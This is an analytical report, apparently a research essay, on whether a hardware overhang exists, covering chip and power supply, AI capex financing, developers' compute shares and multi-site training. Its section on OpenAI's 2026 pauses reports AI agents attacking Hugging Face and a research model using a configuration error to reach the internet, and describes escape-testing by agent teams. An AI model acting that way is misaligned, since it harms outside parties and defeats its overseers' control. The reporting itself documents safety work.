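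The training runs are further from the upper end. Colossus 2 could reach 1e28 FLOP if xAI used 8-bit numbers and trained for 150 days. Epoch's estimate of 2e29 FLOP for a 5-gigawatt campus assumes more efficient chips and a run of over 300 days. A developer could also combine several sites. Microsoft is connecting Fairwater buildings that will together have more than 2 gigawatts of power, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Satya Nadella*.

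### Why chips became the tighter limit

CNAS concluded in May 2026 that power had been the most common limit on AI's growth in 2024 and 2025, but that the tightest limit in 2026 was shifting to chip production. It collected statements from buyers. Altman said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was then chips again. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in March that the bottleneck was memory and had been power in the past. Companies also differ, and Microsoft still called energy its main concern in late 2025.

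CNAS is less convincing about the earlier period, 2024 and 2025. It cites the CSIS report from March 2025, which came out too early to cover most of that year. Chip designers were also using nearly all of the world's advanced packaging capacity that spring, so chips were scarce even while some operators lacked power.

CNAS has better evidence for 2026. It uses the chip shortage to argue against selling chips to China, so scarcity helps its case, but TSMC, Broadcom and OpenAI have different interests and each named part of the chip supply chain as a limit. Those statements depend on American companies being able to keep building data centres in allied countries. CNAS warns that restricting chip exports to those countries could make sites with power the limit again.

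The supplies of chips and power seem close enough that a modest delay to either could make it the bottleneck. If recent growth continues, manufacturers will sell 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026. A rough calculation from Colossus 2's power use per H100 equivalent suggests these would need about 28 gigawatts before cooling, almost as much as the 30 gigawatts that Epoch estimates all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. Patel forecasts that America alone will add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and other countries will add to that.

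Power could become the tighter limit again later in the decade. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, estimates that new power plants will add about 118 gigawatts to what the American grid can supply at peak times by 2030, of which gas and nuclear plants would provide only 37. If data centre operators kept installing 20 gigawatts a year for four years, they would need 80 gigawatts, or about two-thirds of the new supply, while other demand was also growing. They could generate some of it themselves if they could get the turbines.

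## Whether money, or the will to spend it, is the limit

A company has to pay for chips, buildings and turbines long before it earns anything from them. It can use cash from its business, or money from lenders and investors. Even when the money is available, its managers still have to decide to commit it. This willingness to spend was the obvious limit in 2020, when the companies with the largest budgets spent almost nothing on training.

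If managers' reluctance is all that prevents a much larger training run, a hardware overhang exists and could disappear suddenly, because managers can change their minds overnight. A company that has run out of cash and credit can't expand so abruptly.

### Profits no longer cover more than today's spending

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that, as of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex for 2026. Their plans had totaled about $640 billion in January, and Tom's Hardware reported about $725 billion after the first-quarter results. Epoch AI expected AI capex, including that of other companies, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP.

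Until recently the four companies could easily pay for this themselves. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations generated $401.7 billion in cash and they spent $257.4 billion on capex. In the same period a year later, operating cash rose 24% to $498 billion, but capex rose 93% to $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The surplus shrank from $144 billion to about $1 billion.

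Free cash flow, the operating cash a company has left after capex, became negative in the third quarter. The table's figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, except for Alphabet's capex, which is from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
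| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Some of Alphabet's deficit came from a European fine and from inventory for the TPU systems it is starting to sell, so the quarter looks worse than the trend. But Alphabet and Meta have already made the easiest saving by stopping share buybacks, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same period of 2026.

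The four companies can therefore keep spending at about the present rate out of their own cash. If that cash keeps growing by 24% a year, it can pay for only 24% more capex next year, and they will have to raise money elsewhere for any increase beyond that.

### What lenders and investors will advance

The largest companies have had little trouble borrowing so far. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1.16 trillion on capex in 2027 and run a cash deficit of $163 billion. They would then need outside money for about a seventh of that spending, which is a lot to borrow but not obviously too much for companies this profitable.

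Anthropic has shown that investors will give a lot of money to a developer whose revenue is growing fast enough. Its stock market flotation on 18 November was the largest ever, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Technology shares were falling that week, which makes the demand more impressive. However, Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of the stock, and a chip supplier has its own reasons to keep a large customer funded.

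Anthropic received about $79 billion from the sale. It already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus. Its business also covered its costs in the first half of the year, generating about $3.45 billion in free cash flow. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months to September, but nearly all of that was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes.

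OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports. About $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, later put the round at $15 billion. But on 2 December, Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) still gave the figure as $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had extended the deadline.

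Investors were willing to fund OpenAI, since they were paying almost 50% more for its shares than in March. But OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, so the new $11 billion would cover the loss from roughly one more such quarter.

Even Anthropic's position depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Spread over the 17 quarters from October 2026, half of that is

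$450 billion ÷ 17 ≈ $26 billion a quarter

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, when its revenue was about $17 billion. Its average future computing bill is larger than its current revenue. Tully found that 70% of the value of Anthropic's seven main computing contracts, which total $630 billion, can't be cancelled. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

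### Projects that ran short of finance

Money is scarcest among neoclouds, the smaller companies that build data centres and rent out computing power. Large AI developers rely on them for part of their supply. In October, shares in CoreWeave, one of the best known, fell by almost a quarter in a week, and one of its bonds dropped to a price typical of companies in financial distress.

SB Energy, a company controlled by SoftBank, is the clearest example of a builder without enough money. According to Rzeczpospolita's *AI miała być żyłą złota*, the company needs $174 billion to fulfil contracts that should eventually bring in $430 billion, mainly from OpenAI. It has never completed a data centre, and it has postponed the flotation meant to raise some of the money. Nscale, a British company, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic for a site in West Virginia. 정 (2026) reports in *美 AI 데이터센터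 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* that Anthropic could end the contract if Nscale fails to finance the site or misses its deadlines.

Other troubled projects had different problems first. The bank HSBC sold about $300 million of a loan for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico, for around 85% of its face value. By then, the project had been delayed over air and pipeline permits, and Oracle had warned the developer that it might put off payments, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. Microsoft withdrew from an Nscale site in England because the grid connection expected this year may not come until the 2030s.

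Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. The causes include local opposition, delays in getting power and higher borrowing costs, so the count doesn't show how many failed for lack of money. Analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned American projects were credible, though many of the others may never have had a customer or a power supply.

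No developer in these cases abandoned a large site purely because nobody would lend. SB Energy and Nscale come closest, and both could still find the money. As long as chips are scarce, a builder's failure doesn't waste many chips, because its suppliers can sell to a richer buyer. Tight credit may therefore affect who gets the chips more than how many exist.

### What managers are choosing to do

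Managers at the hyperscalers show few signs of limiting their spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and told analysts it could fund the plan. Alphabet also expects a significant increase and has signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend a combined $1 trillion next year.

Microsoft had the money and the will to spend the $50 billion it had planned for the third quarter, but it spent only $45.2 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed outside companies that delivered computing capacity late, as UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports.

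Shareholders are less enthusiastic. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports this alongside its own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budget. The executives answered between May and July, before AI shares fell in the autumn. Neither survey can show whether the investment will pay off, but the fund managers own the shares, and companies that ignore them may find it harder to raise the next $100 billion.

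Albergotti wrote on 1 April that several frontier laboratories had told him they might have bought too little computing power. Some had not expected demand to rise so fast, and others had failed to secure the electricity, chips or data centre leases they needed. A few months earlier, people had been talking about an AI bubble and worrying that companies were building too much.

Albergotti didn't name the laboratories, and a developer raising money benefits if investors hear that demand has exceeded all expectations. Eager buyers can also fail to secure chips, so not all of this was caution. But his report fits both Dario Amodei's explanation in February that Anthropic had deliberately bought less than it might need and TSMC's decision to reduce its capital spending after ChatGPT appeared. Past caution is therefore a likely cause of the present scarcity, though nobody can undo it quickly.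 Albergotti thought that capital was still plentiful and that companies prepared to spend "irresponsible amounts" couldn't get the hardware.

Managers can also hold back for reasons other than cost. After Anthropic's IPO, Amodei said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic delays a larger training run that it has the chips for, it leaves a hardware overhang by choice and could end the delay at any time.

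### Epoch's argument that investment comes in steps

Epoch AI based a forecast on its 2025 argument about stepwise investment. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and releasing its product, so investors must wait longer to see what each expansion earns.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with the longer waits, Epoch expected it to do so around 2035.

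A simple version of the model shows how one extra year per tenfold increase can add up to a delay of about five. Suppose each step multiplies the stock by 2.2. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes

log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 steps

If every step takes a year, a developer that starts in mid-2025 arrives towards the end of 2030. If instead a step takes one year at $15 billion, two years at $150 billion, and so on, the first five steps take about 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2 and 2.4 years, and the final partial step takes almost another year. The total is a little over nine years, so the developer arrives near the end of 2034. The delays add up because each step has to wait for the one before it.

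The result depends heavily on the assumed wait. Epoch acknowledged that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months, which brings the date forward to about 2032 in the simple version. It also accepted that a determined company can build faster, as xAI did with Colossus, and thought investors might find ways to judge returns before a product is finished.

Spending has accelerated since then. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That is a threefold rise, compared with about 1.8-fold for the second step of the simple model. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing rose from around $3 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion this year, tentatively plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus sites in 2027,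 though it may not spend that much.

One good year doesn't refute the model. Epoch was describing a developer's stock of computing power, whereas these figures are yearly bills. Developers also mostly rent from companies that had started building earlier, so they could grow quickly without waiting for their own sites. Epoch expected the longest waits at around $300 billion, when a developer would need new chip factories that take four to five years to build. TSMC and its customers now describe a factory shortage much like the one Epoch foresaw, but it has arrived while individual developers are still spending far less than that.

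Epoch's expectation that investors would be cautious has held up less well. Anthropic bought cautiously at first, then committed far more once its half-year revenue had grown 14-fold. It was investing in steps, but each step took only months because customers started paying almost as soon as the products appeared. It has now signed contracts that run for years, without waiting to see what each expansion earns. OpenAI's slow funding round looks more like what Epoch expected.

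### What continued growth would cost

A well-funded developer can afford a single large training run. At the roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would cost about $11 billion, and one a hundred times the size about $110 billion. Anthropic has enough cash for either, though paying for the larger one would make it hard to honour its contracts. It also couldn't get the chips for the larger run, which would need more than 10 million H100 equivalents for a hundred days, well over half of all those in operation at the end of 2025.

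Keeping up rapid growth for several years is far more expensive. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. A fleet that grows from 1 unit to 4 and then to 16 needs 3 new units in the first year and 12 in the second, so purchases have to quadruple as well. Chips also get cheaper for the work they do. Epoch uses an improvement of about 30% a year in computing per dollar, which gives

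growth in spending = 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1-fold a year

The price of computing may have been falling faster than that. In 2025 the world installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024, while hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70%. This suggests that each dollar bought nearly 60% more computing power, although AI may also have taken a larger share of the spending. At that rate, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, and at either rate it has to more than double.

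For now, only the fastest-growing developers have to increase their spending this quickly. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can't take a larger share of the world's chips, the whole industry has to buy four times as much each year as the year before to keep them growing at that rate. The table starts from Epoch's assumption of $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027 and compares the spending required with what recent growth of 70% a year would provide.

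| Year | Fourfold growth, 30% cheaper computing | Fourfold growth, 60% cheaper computing | Capex growing 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $9.5 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | $16 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

"30% cheaper" means 30% more computing per dollar each year. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, so fourfold growth would cost between 14% and 25% of that by 2030. Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects American spending on AI infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion from 2025 to 2032. He estimates that this is about 3.6% of GDP a year, much more than the country spent on building its railways or motorways. On the more expensive path, the world would spend nearly $10 trillion in 2029 alone.

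Even the slower path of 70% growth a year may not last. It would take AI capital spending to about 4% of 2025's world output by 2030, and the largest spenders have already used up their surplus cash. To sustain that growth, they would need either much higher revenue from AI or lenders willing to provide trillions of dollars.

If capital spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, developers could still train larger models. The same money would buy 30% to 60% more computing power each year, and the new chips would add to those already running. Epoch expects the world's stock of computing power to keep growing for years in that case, but much more slowly than the fourfold annual growth OpenAI has been used to.

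## How much of the existing compute one run could take

A developer that can't get many new chips could still train a larger model on the ones already running. About 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and repeating Grok 4's training in a hundred days would take about 165,000 of them. The size of the largest run on existing hardware depends on how many chips one developer controls, how many it would divert from other work, and whether chips in different places can train a single model together.

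### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share from the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix of models that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier.

According to Epoch's documentation, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and other computing equipment is included, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, which works out at 1,210 H100 equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI had both kinds, as well as some older chips, and its fleet averaged about 900:

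1,900 megawatts × 900 ≈ 1.7 million H100 equivalents

One run could take 11% of the 16 million chips in operation, or 14% if new chips take six months to enter service and only 12 million were running. Epoch therefore gives a range of 10% to 15%.

Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, using rental prices at the time, and got 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, which is reassuring because the methods share few inputs. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatts cover only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch gives a 10% chance that they cover the whole building, which would lower the estimate based on gigawatts by up to 30%.

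The figures for other developers are weaker. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relies mostly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests it used fewer chips, though its chips may also have been cheaper. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but not all of it goes to their AI laboratories. Google says around half of its share goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half of its share for recommendations and adverts. In May, Epoch roughly guessed that each company's AI laboratory got half.

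On those assumptions, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's operating compute, and the laboratories at Google and Meta had another 15%. Cloud companies used perhaps 5% more to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Even with that included, the five developers probably had less than half.

The table gives the central estimates Epoch published in September. The last column assumes a developer uses every chip for one 100-day run, at 35% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers.

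| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 5e27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 5e27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 4e27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 3e27 |
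| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 2e27 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Perhaps 4 million of those were running. If Google trained one model on all 4 million for a hundred days, it could use about 1.2e28 FLOP, more than twice as much as OpenAI could. But it would have to break its contracts with cloud customers, including Anthropic, and interrupt its own products.

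### How quickly the spare share could go

Epoch's illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, assumes that their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third annually and doubles in two and a half years:

20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

The result depends heavily on how fast total compute grows. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did over the latest year Epoch measured, the share doubles in about 19 months instead of two and a half years. If the five developers' combined compute, now 38% of the total, grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, it would reach 100% in under three and a half years.

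OpenAI itself seems to expect somewhat slower growth. It forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch uses, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year after 2025, compared with threefold a year before. More efficient chips would bring the growth in computing power to around 3.4-fold a year.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 from xAI is the largest known transfer of running chips from one frontier developer to another, and it required no new chips or buildings. The site's roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents were about half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, and they increased Anthropic's compute by a quarter. If Anthropic used them for training, its largest possible hundred-day run would rise from 3.6e27 to 4.5e27 FLOP.

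Anthropic may pay a high price, $15 billion a year, which is more than twice its entire 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion. If this covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, but the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the actual hourly price must be lower. xAI could give up Colossus 1 because it was expanding Colossus 2 towards 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

The lease also left the combined share of the five developers unchanged, since both companies are among them. The lease is evidence that a struggling laboratory will give up chips to a more successful one, but it is weak evidence about whether Google's cloud customers or Meta's advertising business would do the same.

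### How a developer divides its chips

A developer can redirect its own computing more easily than somebody else's. According to Epoch's breakdown, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing for inference in 2024 and about $5 billion on computing for research and development. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The research figure is Epoch's assumption, based on OpenAI writing off $1 billion of research computing a year. The figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include forecasts for the last quarter.

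Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

At 35% utilisation, such a run would perform about 2.3e26 FLOP, a little under half of Grok 4's training compute.

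*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending before listing in Hong Kong. In this small sample, final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its video models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, text generated for training, and models never released.

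These are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of computation could be higher. Chips used for experiments sit idle between jobs or while engineers look for faults, whereas a final run keeps them busy. Even if final runs' share of computation were twice their share of spending, it would still be less than half.

OpenAI could have trained a much larger model in 2024 by cancelling experiments and using their compute for the training run. Doing this for several years would have been much harder, because OpenAI uses the experiments to choose the design and settings for its next large run. A developer that skips them risks spending half a billion dollars on a bad model.

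OpenAI's largest training run also seems to take up a smaller share of its fleet than it used to. When OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, its fleet was probably about 200,000 H100 equivalents, so the run used between a fifth and a half of it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs. If these were GB200s, 100,000 of them were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The fleet was growing quickly, so the share was probably lower by the time the run ended.

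A hundred days on 100,000 GB200s would give about 8e26 FLOP, or 1.5e27 with 8-bit numbers. The duration and chip type are uncertain, and "more than 100,000" is only a minimum. But unless the run used several times that many chips, OpenAI had enough for a considerably larger run and used the rest for something else.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because of commercial pressure and a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the change in training.

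Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, the initial training on text, as on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more from post-training by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance.

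In Epoch's example, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks, but it explains how GPT-5 could beat a larger model at tasks such as programming.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, tested methods and training tasks to do this well. It also thinks the necessary experiments would have taken a lot of computing. A sudden increase in chips would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because it would not have produced good training tasks.

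Glenn Lockwood is more critical of very large runs in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026). He supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft before moving to VAST, a data infrastructure company. He describes a model that OpenAI released in February 2025, which must be GPT-4.5, as a poor return on an enormous machine. OpenAI began withdrawing the model two months after its release.

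Lockwood describes such runs as miserable to carry out. The chips were among the first off the production line, and the processors and networking around them were also new, so engineers faced faults nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch the system day and night. A model could also go wrong in ways that wasted weeks of training.

The finished model was then expensive to use. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. Lockwood assumes that OpenAI's profit margin was similar on both and that GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s, which implies

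8 × 15 = 120 GPUs

to answer a single request. Prices are an unreliable guide to hardware, since OpenAI may have raised this one to discourage demand. But GPT-4.5's restricted release, when OpenAI was short of GPUs, also suggests that it was costly to run.

Lockwood says developers now prefer shorter runs on moderately sized models. A job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000, and the developer finds out much sooner if it has failed. He bases this on usage data from a couple of dozen training runs at companies he doesn't name, and says his talk was partly extrapolation and opinion. He thinks cloud companies are still opening giant sites mainly because they committed to them years ago. Microsoft, for instance, first bought land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023.

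OpenAI's flagship model Astra is evidence against Lockwood's argument. It was released four months after the argument was published and came from OpenAI's largest run ever. Epoch had predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to bigger runs, because post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months and couldn't keep growing that fast for long. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months. Further increases would then require a larger total run.

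### Whether capacity counts if nobody would gain from using it

Lockwood thinks developers have plenty of chips for a larger run and are right not to attempt one. That is still a hardware overhang by the definition used here, because the capacity exists whether or not the resulting model would be good. If Lockwood is right, the overhang would be fairly harmless, since the first company to use it would get an expensive model that few people wanted.

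Capacity that is useless with today's methods may be valuable within a year, because the return on a larger run can change while the hardware stays the same. A GPT-4.5-sized run looked like a mistake in early 2025, but by 2026 OpenAI had evidently found a larger run worthwhile. Between those dates, Epoch pointed out that companies had kept building data centres while training runs grew slowly, so scaling "could come back with a vengeance".

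The new methods also reduce how much arithmetic a fleet can do. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time producing attempts at tasks, and the chips run far below peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could perform about 1.5e27 FLOP in a hundred days, instead of 5e27. A developer therefore has less room to scale up reinforcement learning than the usual calculation suggests.

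### Training one model at several sites

Almost every large estimate of spare capacity assumes that chips in different places can train the same model together. In the standard method, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to adjust every parameter. The sites must combine their gradients before starting the next batch so that all the copies stay identical.

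Epoch's 2024 study examined whether the distance between data centres would make a shared training run too slow. It modelled the main American data centres as connected by a fibre-optic loop 11,000 kilometres long. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a size that people have speculated OpenAI reached with GPT-4, this delay would allow a run of 6e31 FLOP, far more than the chips could support.

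The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the distance. Epoch took a model with 16 trillion parameters, each needing 8 bits in the exchange, and a single network switch that can carry 51.2 trillion bits a second. The data has to cross the link twice:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

There are 26 million seconds in 300 days, so the sites could combine gradients about 5 million times. At 60 million tokens a batch, they would get through about 3.1e14 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

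6 × 1.6e13 × 3.1e14 ≈ 3e28 FLOP

Even one switch would allow a training run 60 times the size of Grok 4's, and Epoch thought developers could install 8 to 32 for each pair of data centres. It expected the links to carry 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits a second by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, and thought they would cost little compared with the chips.

Developers have begun to split training runs across sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it isn't clear how far apart they were. Lockwood notes that Microsoft is building several Fairwater systems with the stated aim of training across distant regions.

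But the calculation only covers the links between sites, and a developer's chips differ in more than location. OpenAI rents from several cloud companies and uses several generations of Nvidia chips. Anthropic's chips would be even harder to combine. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025, about half of them, measured by power, were Amazon's Trainium2, and the rest were Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Engineers would have to make the model train the same way on all three designs, and give slower sites less work so that the others didn't have to wait for them.

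Anthropic's largest block of identical chips was at New Carlisle, where about 700,000 Trainium2 chips had the computing power of 470,000 H100s. That was 40% of Anthropic's fleet, enough for about 1.4e27 FLOP in a hundred days. A developer planning a run at short notice would probably start with a block like this and add other sites only if the extra compute justified the added difficulty.

### The runs OpenAI held back in 2026

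In 2026 OpenAI delayed large runs because of safety concerns, not chips or profit. In July its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it improved its safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

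Some of the chips stayed in use during the pause for smaller training runs, other research and work on products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under stricter security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI began another pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security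 concerns*.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. As of early December, there was no newer public information about its frontier training, including any report of another pause. More pauses may follow, since the company said in September that it expected to need them as the technology develops and new problems appear, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

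While the large run was on hold, OpenAI had a hardware overhang in the simplest sense. It had planned a larger run, presumably had the chips for it, and chose not to start. The two pauses probably had little effect on model size. They lasted 25 days in all, and if record runs grow fivefold a year, a 25-day delay leaves the record about 11% lower than it would have been. The largest run was delayed longer, but by less than two months, which would lower the record by at most about 25%.

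OpenAI's computing capacity has been quadrupling each year, so if the company paused training for a year but kept buying chips, its next run could be four times as large as the one it postponed.

### If a government pooled the chips

No company except perhaps Google can use much more than a tenth of the world's AI chips for one run, but a government might be able to. Epoch estimated in July 2025 that an American national project could complete a run of about 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private computing resources and spent on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes.

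Besides working from the Apollo programme's budget, Epoch added up the chips that American companies could be expected to own. Nvidia's sales trend implied about 27 million H100 equivalents. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, these could perform

27 million × 2e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

in a hundred days. Much of the gain would come simply from putting everyone's chips under one organisation. Epoch reckoned that this alone would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five, which is about a year's normal growth.

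Epoch calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power if the government gathered them at one site. It considered this feasible because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project first priority for equipment and electricity.

The power figure looks too low. It seems to assume that chips working at 40% of their peak speed draw only 40% of their rated power. At Colossus 2's ratio of 1,160 H100 equivalents per megawatt, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts before cooling. More efficient chips would reduce that by 2027, but are unlikely to cut it to a third. The government could avoid the problem by leaving existing chips where they are and connecting the sites, but it would have to make Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips work together.

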